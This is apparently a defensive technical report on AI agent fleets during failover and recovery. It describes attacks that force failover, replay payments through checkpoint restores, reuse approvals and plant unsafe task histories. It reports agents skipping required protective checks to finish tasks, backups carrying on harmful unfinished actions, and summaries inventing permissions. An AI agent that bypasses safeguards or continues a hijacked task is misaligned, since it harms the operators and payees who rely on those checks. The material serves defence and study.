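A failover can look successful and still leave the fleet less secure. The backup may finish the task on time and pay each invoice once, but skip a check that the original agent would have made. Recovery that restores a system's function but drops one of its protections is a security downgrade. The backup may also inherit a compromise, because it often receives the history, files or credentials of an agent that an attacker has already influenced.

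Suppose the invoice company lets agents pay into a new bank account only after a separate service has confirmed who owns it. If that service stops responding, an agent trying to finish its task may find a way to pay without the check. The task then counts as completed, and nobody notices the missing check until an attacker supplies the account number.

### Agents that drop a protection to finish a task

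Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, measured how often this happens. They gave seven models 12 kinds of task in which a protective step has to come first. For example, an agent had to back up a file before changing it, scan a report before uploading it, or validate its access before querying a database. Each model attempted each task three times without faults, three with random faults and three with faults in the protective service, for 756 runs in total. The researchers judged the outcome by the actual files, uploads and queries. The table covers the runs that ended normally.

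| Condition | All runs without the required protection | Runs that lost it after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | 33.5% | – |
| Random faults | 37.2% | 9 of 247 (3.6%) |
| Targeted faults | 49.4% | 41 of 249 (16.5%) |

In 39 of the 50 runs that lost a protection after a fault, the agent still completed the task. An operator who monitors only whether tasks are completed would miss most of these downgrades. Targeted faults did more damage than random ones partly because they reached the protective service more often, but an attacker would choose targeted faults.

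About a third of the runs lacked the protection even when nothing had failed, so recovery was only part of the problem. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but it had skipped the protection from the start in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its targeted-fault runs.

A second experiment, with four models and 1,296 runs, tested whether better information would help. Agents dropped the protection in about 30% of runs when the service reported a clear failure, and in 31 to 34% when it reported an incomplete or unknown result. Signed evidence didn't reliably stop them either. In 68 runs, agents went ahead after a verification tool correctly showed that the protection was missing.

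### How an attacker can force a failover

In attacker-induced failover, an attacker makes one service fail so that work moves to a less secure path. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who can't change any instructions or tools and can only make a protective service fail temporarily. The attacker may not need to break into anything to do this. If two applications share a request quota for a scanning service, someone who controls one of them can use up the quota so that the other application's agents can't scan their files. The upload service still works, so those agents can finish their task by uploading the files unscanned.

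An attacker could do the same to the invoice company's account-checking service and then send invoices with a false account number. If agents skipped the check 16.5% of the time, as in the experiment, and the cases were independent, ten invoices would give the attacker about an 84% chance (1 − 0.835^10) of at least one unchecked payment. The actual rate would depend on the company's models and permissions.

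A weak backup is more dangerous than its rare use suggests, because attackers can choose to strike while it is running. Suppose hidden instructions take over the main model in 2% of attempts and the backup in 10%, and the fleet spends 1% of its time on the backup. An attack at a random moment succeeds with probability 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 2.1%. If the attacker first forces a failover by disabling the main model, or waits for a public outage, the probability rises to 10%.

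Attackers can also exploit an agent's restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a dishonest payee who controls the service that confirms receipts. After a payment goes through, the service sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent, which restarts from a checkpoint made before the payment and pays again. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The simulated bank could detect duplicates, but the agent had generated a new reference number for the second payment. A reference built from the supplier's name and the invoice number would have stayed the same.

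Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe to Resume?* that repeated restores can also give an attacker repeated attempts at a check whose result varies. Suppose a fraud check misses a false invoice 5% of the time, independently on each attempt. An attacker who can crash the agent after each rejection, before it records the result, has a 1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 19% chance of getting the invoice through in four attempts. The checking service can prevent this by keeping its own record of the first result.

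### ARGUS

Ma and colleagues address this with a program called ARGUS, which attaches security conditions to the effects of an action instead of to a sequence of tools. If the instructions are to scan, authorise and then upload, an agent that finds another upload tool can skip the scan and authorisation. ARGUS requires both to be valid for every upload, whichever tool performs it.

The operator first writes down the conditions for each sensitive effect, and these conditions still apply if a tool fails. ARGUS then collects evidence that the conditions hold. It ties each scan to the file's exact contents and destination, so a changed file needs a new scan. An agent can also submit a recovery plan, which ARGUS tries out on isolated copies. For example, it accepts a plan that copies a file before changing it and rejects one that makes the copy afterwards, even though both use the same tools.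 ARGUS checks the conditions again immediately before each real action.

The researchers tested ARGUS in a separate experiment with four models and 864 runs. They observed 97 violations in the 288 runs without enforcement and none in the 576 runs with it. They note that a correctly built gate should allow no violations, so this result mainly confirms that the gate worked on the test tasks.

Blocking unsafe actions often left the work unfinished. While the protective service was failing, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks when ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions, and 21 of 33 when ARGUS also gave it guidance on a safe alternative. With the same guidance, DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 tasks to 35 of 35. The plan checker probably contributed little to these gains, since agents carried out only 21 approved plans in the whole experiment.

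The 12 kinds of task ran in a small local environment with conditions the researchers had defined in advance, but a company may not have written down all of its own conditions. ARGUS also protects only actions that pass through its enforcement point. If an invoice agent holds the bank's payment key, it can bypass ARGUS by contacting the bank directly. Backup agents' actions are also unprotected if the company installs ARGUS only for its main agents. Giving the payment key only to the enforcement point would be safer, because an agent that bypassed it couldn't pay.

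### Backup models with weaker safeguards

Switching to a backup model can weaken security even if the tools stay the same. The main provider may screen requests for hidden instructions while the backup provider doesn't, or the company may have tested its safety instructions on only the main model.

An agent's model can also change without any action by the operator. *Permission Denied* (2026) evaluated coding agents on a service that sends some requests for Claude Fable 5 to a different model when a classifier detects a possible dual use. The fallback model answered at least one request in 27.6% of 801 trials, and it answered 29.9% of all requests. Operators therefore need to record which model answered each request, because tests of the main model may not apply to all of the fleet's work. The figures don't measure a loss of protection, since the switch is a safety measure.

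How much security a fleet loses depends on both the original model and its backup. In Ma and colleagues' test with a failing protective service and no enforcement, Qwen Plus lost the protection in 75% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 47%. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, gave several models the same 20 harmful requests. GLM-5.3 Flash carried out 10% of them and Qwen3.8-27B 90%, so a company that failed over from the first to the second would lose a lot of protection against such requests. Neither experiment switched a running fleet between providers, so the results compare possible backups but don't measure how much security is lost in a real failover.

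### Old credentials and outdated standby images

A backup restored from an old copy may bring back permissions that have expired or already been used. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a manager gives an agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, a dishonest employee restores the agent to its state just after the approval. The agent again holds the approval and has no memory of using it, so the employee can have the agent delete another customer's data.

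In the experiment, the server accepted both attempts to reuse an approval when it checked only whether the approval was genuine. When it also kept a record of used approvals, it rejected every attempt. Zheng and colleagues also cite a 2024 report about Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys. After Vault was restored from a saved copy, a single-use token that had already been used reappeared and could not be revoked.

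Ma and colleagues tested a wider range of outdated permissions with 112 scripted actions, including payments. In some cases, for example, the permission had expired or changed in scope since the agent planned its recovery, and in others the authorisation service was unavailable. A version of ARGUS that checked the current permission before each action stopped all 112, while one that relied on the permissions from the start of the session stopped none. The drawback of checking each time is that agents can't carry out sensitive actions while the authorisation service is down.

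A restore can also leave a system with old files and newer records about them. Wu, Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a malicious skill on the agent framework Hermes. The agent removed malware from a software project, and a trusted scanner confirmed that the project was clean. The skill then caused an error, and the user restored the files from a checkpoint made before the cleanup. The agent still had the passing scan result, so it released the infected version. Both the scan result and the checkpoint were genuine. Tying the scan result to the contents of the files, as ARGUS does, would have exposed the mismatch.

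Standby images, the saved copies from which an operator starts new agents, create a similar risk. If the invoice company rebuilds its images once a month, they are about two weeks old on average. A weakness that the company fixed yesterday on all 1,000 running agents may still be in the images, and an attacker could try to crash a fixed agent so that an unfixed one replaces it. This is an inference from how restores work, and none of these studies measured how often standby images lack fixes.

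The control plane can reduce the risk by checking a backup's software version against the running agents' version before assigning it work. It should also issue the backup new credentials, because those in the image may be outdated or stolen. Both precautions take time, so the company needs to prepare them before an emergency.

### Successors that continue an unsafe task

Even a fully updated backup can inherit a compromise through the task's history. To measure this, Wu, Ying and colleagues built RogueHandoff-20, which has 20 scenarios covering areas such as refunds, medical records and software releases. In each, an agent can inspect the situation, take a harmful action or resolve the problem safely.

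The researchers used a version of Qwen with weakened safeguards to write the beginning of each unsafe task. This version received a harmful request, looked up the relevant facts and chose the harmful action, but the recorded history stopped before that action took effect. The researchers then gave the history to the tested model as its own earlier work, with the instruction "Continue". For comparison, they also gave each model a legitimate task and, separately, the same harmful request without the history. They counted harm only if the tested model itself carried out the forbidden action.

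| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct malicious request | Harm after inheriting the unsafe task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |

A model that usually refuses a harmful request may therefore carry it out when it appears to be work in progress. For Qwen3.8-27B, the difference was only one scenario out of 20, which is weak evidence. The increases for the other models were much larger.

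These results matter for failover. Suppose an attacker uses hidden instructions to persuade an invoice agent to pay them, and the agent crashes just before sending the payment. If the orchestrator gives the full history to a backup and tells it to continue, the backup is in much the same position as the tested models. Even if the main model handles ordinary invoices safely, that is little evidence of what the backup will do.

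The unfinished action seems to matter more than the length of the history. When DeepSeek V4 Flash received only about 28%, 53% or 75% of the earlier agent's output, it did no harm, but it didn't resolve any of these cases safely either. It timed out or left them unfinished. When it received the full output, which ended in the harmful action, it did harm in 85% of cases. GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 6 of 60 shortened cases, and in all six the history ended with a complete request to use a tool.

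The histories were synthetic, and each model attempted each scenario only once per condition. A real history from an agent that went wrong might have a different effect. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to that. In a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, GPT-4o-mini gradually gave in to pressure to buy environmentally friendly shares instead. Newer models working alone resisted the same pressure for 30 steps. But when Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash took over from GPT-4o-mini after 30 steps, they continued its mistake and often made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the study's trading tests.

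Menon and colleagues took the history for that takeover test from a single GPT-4o-mini run, so the test doesn't show how common the effect is. But it suggests that a strong backup can inherit bad habits from a weaker agent, even when there is no attacker and nobody made the history unsafe on purpose.

### Mutation, contagion and recovery

Wu, Ying and colleagues use their results to explain how a whole fleet might get out of control. They call the first spontaneous deviation a mutation. Contagion occurs when another agent receives the unsafe plan and adopts it, and recovery occurs when an affected agent corrects itself. In their model, an operator can also end an agent's infectious period by isolating or resetting it. The agents' weights stay the same because the unsafe plan exists only in their context.

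Even rare mutations become likely in a large fleet. For example, 1,000 agents making 100 decisions each make 100,000 decisions a day. If each decision has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a mutation, there is a 63% chance of at least one per day. RogueHandoff-20 can't estimate such a low rate, because zero mutations in 20 normal tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

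Whether the deviation spreads depends on the reproduction number. In the simplest case, it is

R = dq

where d is the average number of agents that receive the unsafe history from one affected agent, and q is the probability that a recipient adopts it and can pass it on. Suppose q is 0.55, the rate at which GLM-5.3 did harm. If each affected agent hands its task to one successor, R is 0.55, and a chain reaches an average of 1/(1 − 0.55) ≈ 2.2 agents, including the first. If an orchestrator splits each task among four successors and gives all of them the full history, R rises to 2.2 and the behaviour can spread through the fleet.

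This calculation treats the benchmark's harm rate as a transmission rate, which the researchers did not measure. They tested a single handoff and did not demonstrate an autonomous cascade. In another test, two separate containers started by a public evaluation tool could exchange data over a default network, but the test involved no models and the researchers supplied the address. Together, the results show that a path can exist and that a recipient may act on what it receives, but not that agents would find the path and spread the behaviour themselves.

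### What to hand over

The operator can choose how much of the handoff state a successor receives. Passing on more history saves work but gives an attack more ways to continue.

| Handoff | What it preserves | What it may carry or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | Facts, reasoning, failed attempts and unfinished actions | Hidden instructions, false claims, old approvals and harmful unfinished actions |
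| Checked summary | The main facts, current restrictions and next steps | Errors the check misses, and details the summary leaves out |
| Original request and verified results | The task and whatever an outside system can confirm | Hidden instructions in the original request or documents; loses unverified work |

Giving the successor the full history works well for continuity, as Pandey and Singh found in ContinuityBench. This is reasonable after a simple crash in a low-risk task, but the orchestrator should remove unfinished actions and have the successor decide on them again. It should also get current permissions from the control plane, because an old message recording an approval doesn't prove that the approval still holds. *CONTINUITY* (2026) uses the term "security-context discontinuity" for cases where a security-relevant fact is lost, weakened or attached to something else between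 two controls.

A summary can remove an attacker's exact wording, but it can also weaken a restriction. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a handoff that mentioned a missing security approval but called it a formality, so the next agent tried to send the document anyway. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of handoffs no longer presented the restriction as binding, and agents chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. When the handoff left the missing approval for a later agent to sort out, the figure was 60.8%.

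Adding four facts to weakened handoffs cut the share of runs with forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. The handoffs now stated that the action was blocked, what was missing, who could resolve it and what the agent could do in the meantime. Leaving out the first fact led to forbidden actions in 7% of runs, while leaving out any one of the others led to none. These were synthetic office tasks, and the receiving agents had instructions to trust the handoff and not to treat mere caveats as obstacles. Agents with other instructions might do better with the same weakened handoffs.

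Summaries can also include permissions that the record doesn't support. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) studied summaries that two small open models wrote when their history became too long. In new test cases, 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's contained such a permission. These are minimum estimates, because the reviewers read only the summaries that a program had flagged. At those rates, a fleet with 1,000 handoffs a day would produce about 1 to 13 such summaries daily. One summary still listed an approval after the person who gave it had withdrawn it.

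When Chu replaced the false permissions with neutral text, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 out of 120 runs. In a later set of runs, they fell less, from 17 to 11 out of 48. Chu decided to combine the results in the first comparison only after seeing them, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Adding the correct permissions to the summary only partly overrode a false approval that Chu had planted. A checker should therefore delete a false permission, not just add a correction.

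The most cautious option is to give the successor only the original request and results that someone has verified independently of the old agent. For an invoice, these could be the invoice itself, the bank's record of payments and the supplier's account details from the company's database. The control plane adds the keys of any unconfirmed payments so the successor doesn't pay twice. The successor has to repeat the rest of the work, which might take a minute for an invoice but days for a research task.

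This option doesn't help if the attack was in the original invoice, so after a suspected takeover the operator should withhold the invoice too. The successor should also start from a clean copy, in case the old agent's configuration file contains a worm. Since a silent agent may have been taken over or may have just crashed, the company could use this cautious handoff for all payments and pass on full histories only for tasks that can do little harm.

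## Why backups fail together

A backup helps only if it still works when the original fails. People usually justify redundancy by multiplying failure probabilities. If each of two model providers is down 1% of the time, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. This is correct only if the failures are independent. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from something they both depend on, the invoice fleet would have no model for about 9.5 hours a year. A common-cause failure is the failure of several components at once from one shared cause.

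### Three voting agents

Suppose three agents read the account number on every invoice, and the company uses the number that at least two of them report. Each agent fails on a share p = 5% of invoices. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two agents fail on the same invoice is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.7%

Let β be the fraction of each agent's failures that come from a cause shared by all three. This cause then occurs with probability βp. When it is absent, each agent still fails for its own reasons with probability

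q = (p − βp) / (1 − βp)

and the vote as a whole fails with probability

P = βp + (1 − βp)(3q² − 2q³)

If β is 0.2, the shared cause contributes 1% and the agents' separate failures contribute about 0.5%, so P is about 1.5%. That is twice what it would be if the agents failed independently, but still much lower than for a single agent.

| β | One agent | Three agents | Five agents | Any number of agents, at best |
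|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% | Close to 0% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Adding agents reduces only the separate failures, so P can't fall below βp. The program that counts the votes can also fail. If it fails 5% of the time, the vote is no more reliable than a single agent, however many agents vote.

The calculation counts any two failures as a failure of the vote. But two agents that misread an account number independently will rarely report the same wrong number. When their numbers differ, the vote has no majority, and the company can ask a person. If the shared scanner misreads a digit, however, the agents all report the same wrong number and the vote looks unanimous.

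Agents can also fail together without sharing any component, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose each agent misreads 41% of the hardest tenth of invoices and 1% of the rest, again averaging 5%. Even if the agents fail independently on each invoice, the majority is wrong on about 37% of the hardest invoices and 3.7% of all invoices.

### When an attacker finds the shared flaw

An operator can estimate β from past accidents, but the estimate is of little use for predicting attacks. In ordinary use, the agents rarely meet an input that misleads their shared model. An attacker who finds such an input can send it deliberately, which raises p above 5%. If a malicious invoice misleads each agent independently with 90% probability, a majority vote of three agents fails 97% of the time. Voting makes the more likely result even more likely, so it helps the attacker once p is above 50%.

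An attack can also make agents fail almost simultaneously. An accidental flaw might affect one agent on Monday and another on Thursday, when each receives an unusual invoice, but an attacker can send the same malicious invoice to all 20 groups within a minute. The fleet can absorb the loss of 200 agents but not of 1,000, and replacements that run the same model would be vulnerable to the same invoice.

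### A test of triple redundancy

In November 2026, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a vote among three real models in *More Agents, More Reliable?*. Each model read images of a European Chemicals Agency web page about a substance and listed the page's hazard statements, the standard warnings about dangers such as flammability. The vote kept every statement that at least two models had reported. An answer counted as correct only if the whole list matched the agency's record.

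The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. Each received the pages for each of nine substances ten times. Gemini lost three of its 90 runs to server errors.

| | Failed runs | Substances with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0 of 90 | 0 of 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 1 of 9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 3 of 9 |
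| Vote of all three | 1 of 90 | 1 of 9 |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures. It failed once, when a server error removed Gemini's answer for acetone. The two remaining agents then had to agree on every statement, and Qwen omitted one. Fleet operators should therefore test how the vote works when an agent is missing.

These results can't show whether the vote is better or worse than the best agent alone. GPT-5 mini made no mistakes, so the vote could not improve on it. The 90 runs also contain much less information than 90 different substances would. Qwen failed all ten runs on each of three substances, so repeating a substance mostly gave the same result. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance as a single test, their failure-rate estimates ranged from 0.4 to 34% for GPT-5 mini. For the vote, they ranged from 0.4 to 32% or from 12 to 40%, depending on whether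 a substance with one failed run in ten counted as a failure.

The experiment also does not give an estimate of β. Gemini and Qwen never failed in the same run, though about three joint failures would be expected if they failed independently. However, Gemini's failures all came from one substance and Qwen's from three others. Agents failed only on substances with more than one hazard statement, and there were seven of these. If one of the seven were picked at random for Gemini and three for Qwen, the picks would not overlap 4/7 of the time.

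The researchers recommend comparing a vote with the best available agent. If three agents fail independently 1%, 10% and 30% of the time, at least two fail at once about 3.3% of the time. The company would do better to use the most reliable agent alone, if it could be sure which one that was.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Models from different companies make mistakes that overlap considerably, which limits how much combining them can reduce β. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, with most of the data coming from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions that covered 349 and 71 models. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Picking wrong answers at random would have produced 13%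 and 33%.

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when their companies and architectures differed. Using two of the best models may therefore provide less diversity than an operator would expect from their different names. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

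A second model can also be a poor reviewer if it makes the same mistakes as the first. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger overlap in forecasting. Over 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If n forecasts have equally large errors with correlation r, their average is about as good as that of

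n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasts. For these three models, that is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2. Wang and Saxena cite a similar result from a prediction market, where ten models were worth about 1.4 independent ones.

None of these figures measures β. Kim's percentages show how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Some of the overlap may also come from faulty test questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Even so, an operator who assumes that models from different companies fail independently is probably overestimating the protection they provide.

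### What else has to differ

The model is only one thing that two agents can share. For the invoice fleet, each kind of diversity protects against a different failure.

| What differs | What it protects against | What the agents may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An input that misleads one model | Training data, and so similar mistakes |
| Provider | One company's outage or stolen administrator account | A data centre, a network or the same open model |
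| Cloud | The failure of one cloud company's servers | A login service or the model provider's own software |
| Prompt | A badly worded instruction | A mistaken company policy behind both prompts |
| Tools | A fault in one document scanner | A software library used in both scanners |
| Data | A false entry in one supplier list | An older list from which someone copied both |

A company's backups can be independent in one way but not in others. An open model has the same flaws on two different hosts, and two different models can go down together if they come from the same provider.

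Wang and Saxena's experiments show how shared data can cancel out the benefit of using different models. Three models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, sold all their shares after a fake headline. In a simulated market where 400 agents made the same decision, the headline caused a crash in every run because all the sell orders arrived within one decision cycle. The researchers also rated 15 academic designs for trading agents on four measures of robustness to market stress, and 12 got no credit on at least one measure. None of the papers described both recording where a piece of news came from and checking it against a second source.

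Two providers can also share a dependency that neither customer contract mentions. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, June 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month for the data centre. SpaceX also owns SpaceXAI, which makes the competing model Grok. A company that used Claude with Grok as its backup would have depended on SpaceX for both Grok and some of Claude's computing capacity.

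OpenAI (2026) traces its outage of 23 July 2026 to a network maintenance failure at an infrastructure provider, which disrupted traffic in one region. Service recovered after about three and a half hours. The provider's automatic denial-of-service protection then caused a second disruption, and full recovery took another three hours. A backup that used the same network provider in that region could have failed both times.

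### The outages of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to be down at once. The times in the table are in Pacific Time, from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

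| Company | First reported or known problem | Recovery | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6:23 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| SpaceXAI | Between 6:23 and 7:45 | 10:05 | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| OpenAI | 7:43 | Fix at 8:17, more errors later | A routing error |

Nobody had confirmed a common cause when Xinhua published its report on 4 September. A link between the Claude and Grok failures is plausible, because Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX and SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners". But SpaceXAI didn't name those partners, and Anthropic, which also uses data centres from several other companies, didn't say which infrastructure had failed.

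OpenAI's failure is harder to link to the others. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime that day, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were working normally. Some people suggested that users of Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, since OpenAI's problem began 80 minutes after Anthropic's first report, but OpenAI blamed a routing error and didn't mention extra load.

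All three providers could go down together by coincidence, but this is less likely than it may seem. Suppose each has a two-hour outage every ten days on average, at random times. All three would then be down together less than once a century. If the outages happened only during the same 40 working hours each week, perhaps because engineers make more changes then, it would happen about once every seven or eight years.

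A company choosing a backup can't estimate β for these providers without knowing what they share. It could ask each provider for a list of the data centres, networks and login services it relies on, and it could keep a third provider ready for urgent payments.

### Byzantine agreement

A simple vote needs a trusted party to count it. The vote then needs 2f + 1 agents to outvote f faulty ones, so three agents are enough to tolerate one faulty agent. If the agents have to agree among themselves, the group must be larger, because a faulty agent can tell different things to different peers.

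Suppose orchestrator A tells workers B and C whether to pay an invoice, and the workers then compare what they heard. B heard "pay", but C reports that A said "hold". Either A gave two different orders or C is lying, and B can't tell which.

A fourth participant, worker D, solves the problem. Each worker now has three reports of A's order, one direct and two from the other workers. If one worker lies, the two honest workers still have two true reports each, so both follow A's order. If A lies, the three honest workers have the same three reports after exchanging what they heard, so they apply the same rule and make the same decision.

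Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that reaching agreement despite f arbitrary faults takes at least 3f + 1 participants. Their proof assumes that messages arrive within a known time and that recipients know who sent them, but that agents can misreport what others said. Signatures prevent this misreporting, so fewer participants are enough. But if messages can take an unknown time to arrive, agreement again requires at least 3f + 1 participants, even with signatures.

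By this rule, 1,000 invoice agents could tolerate 333 arbitrary faults. But the protocol guarantees only that the honest agents reach the same decision, and that they keep their initial value if they all started with the same one. If every honest agent starts with the same wrong account number from the scanner, they will agree on that wrong number.

When agents answer in open-ended text, two honest agents may describe the same judgment in different words, and an ordinary protocol treats these as different values. The company can avoid this by having agents agree on a fixed field, such as an amount or a yes-or-no decision. If it instead uses a language model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, that model becomes a new shared component.

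It is also unclear which agents count as faulty. Honest agents may disagree on a question such as "Does this invoice look suspicious?", and the basic guarantee of Byzantine agreement then doesn't specify which answer they must choose. If every agent that sincerely reaches the wrong conclusion counts as faulty, the operator can't know f in advance. Agents that read one another's answers before voting can also create a false consensus. Byzantine agreement is therefore better suited to questions with exact answers, such as which agent currently holds the right to pay an invoice.

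One exploit can break the limit on f. If all 1,000 agents use the same model and all read a malicious message that can take them over, the number of faulty agents goes from 0 to 1,000. The proof is still correct, but its assumption no longer holds. To survive the loss of any one model, the company must run no more than 333 agents on each, so it needs at least four models. To survive separate exploits against two models, it needs at least seven. These numbers are enough only if no exploit works on more models than the company planned for, and the research on correlated errors makes that doubtful.

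### What diversity costs

Every additional model, tool or cloud adds software to update, credentials to protect and tests to run, and gives an attacker another place to look for a weakness. Suppose each platform independently has a 10% chance per year of a flaw that lets an attacker take it over. The effect of using three platforms then depends on how many the attacker needs to control.

| Arrangement | Chance per year that the attacker succeeds |
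|---|---|
| One platform | 10% |
| Three platforms, any one can pay | 27% |
| Three platforms, two must approve a payment | 2.8% |
| Three platforms, all three must approve | 0.1% |

With three platforms that can each pay on their own, the company is less likely to lose its whole fleet at once but more likely to suffer some theft. If agents on all three also hold the same payment key, an attacker who compromises the weakest platform can access all the payments. If two platforms must approve each payment, their diversity helps prevent theft, provided the attacker can't reach both through a shared component such as the control plane. Payments then need at least two working platforms, and if all three had to approve, a single outage would stop them.

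The backup may well be the weakest model, because a company has little reason to spend time testing a model it rarely uses. A small, cheap model can be useful as one of several voters, but it shouldn't be authorized to make payments alone when the others fail.

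## Containing a compromised fleet and restoring it

Once an operator suspects a compromise, it has to decide whether the cause is an attack or a fault, limit the spread, save the evidence, revoke credentials, rebuild the agents and test them before they return to work. Doing these steps in the wrong order can destroy evidence or allow the rebuilt agents to be compromised again.

### Detecting a cascade with CASPIAN

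A filter that reads one message at a time can miss an attack that moves from a message into memory and from there into a tool call. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, May 2026) describes a monitor that follows influence through four channels: messages, memory, tools and execution. The execution channel covers signs such as errors, delays and the amount of text an agent processes.

After every turn, CASPIAN estimates how much each agent influenced each of the others in each channel. Let u be what agent i did, v what agent j did, and h a summary of j's earlier behaviour in that channel. The influence of i on j is the conditional mutual information

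I(u; v | h)

or how much u helps to predict v for someone who already knows h. Including h keeps the monitor from linking two agents merely because both carry on with their usual work. The result is still a statistical prediction and doesn't prove that one agent caused the other's behaviour.

CASPIAN combines the channels into one matrix and computes its two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence. The gap between them is

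g = 1 − λ₂/λ₁

In normal teamwork the gap stays wide. In a cascade, total influence grows and the gap narrows as separate streams of influence start to reinforce each other. CASPIAN issues a warning when λ₁ and λ₁ + λ₂ have both risen since the last turn and g has fallen. It then declares a cascade immediately if a strong enough path runs through the agents and the pattern either changes abruptly or spreads over several channels. Otherwise it watches for 1/g turns, rounded up (four turns if g is 0.25), and declares a cascade if the warning holds in at least half of those turns and the pattern changes or spreads at least once.

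The researchers ran 727 scenarios, 558 of them attacks, on four frameworks for small teams of agents. At a threshold that also flagged 5% of harmless runs, CASPIAN detected 79.0% of attacks, or 61.2% when it could use only messages. On the AutoGen framework, it detected 86.8%. The best competing method that analyses links between agents detected 64.5% there, and a language model that read the whole run afterwards detected 71.3%. CASPIAN added less than 1% to the time per turn.

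The 79.0% figure uses the highest score from a complete run, which an operator knows only after the run ends. CASPIAN's live alerts caught 74.3% of attacks within five turns, but they follow a different rule, so the 5% false-alarm rate doesn't apply to them. The results for one framework, LLM Debate, conflict. The comparison with other detectors gives a detection rate of 84%, but the rates for individual attack types are all between 72% and 76%.

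Even a 5% false-alarm rate would be high for a large fleet. If the invoice fleet completes 1,000 runs a day and one contains an attack, the operator would get about 50 false alarms a day and detect the attack on about four days out of five. An alert should therefore trigger something minor, such as holding a group's payments for a few minutes, rather than a shutdown.

CASPIAN also identifies the agent where a cascade began, the one that amplified it most and the one that relayed it. It identified the origin correctly in 73 to 86% of successful attacks, depending on the framework and benchmark, but identified all three agents correctly in only 33 to 51%. An operator who quarantines only the suspected origin would often leave the amplifying or relaying agent connected. Venkatesh and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the monitor, and CASPIAN works best with records from all four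 channels.

### Deciding whether it is an attack or a fault

A CASPIAN alert doesn't show whether anyone intended harm, because an unintentional error can spread in the same way. Other evidence may take days or weeks to collect, as three large outages in November 2026 showed.

Microsoft's email service failed on 12 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide on 13 November, and transactions at the bank JPMorgan Chase slowed on 16 November. Asianet Newsable's *Why Are US Banks Reporting Outages?* (2026) reports that some bank customers suspected a cyberattack. Jalopnik's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that early speculation about the FAA halt centred on the agency's new AI tools, and that the Homeland Security Secretary had not ruled out a cyberattack.

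Officials and company leaders called the three outages unrelated, according to Boston 25 News' *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks*. On 17 November Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, ruled out cyberattacks. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that he blamed the outages on companies now patching their software on a much larger scale. This explanation fits only partly, because Microsoft's defect came from a fix that the company had first deployed in July, and the FAA's trouble began when a router was installed.

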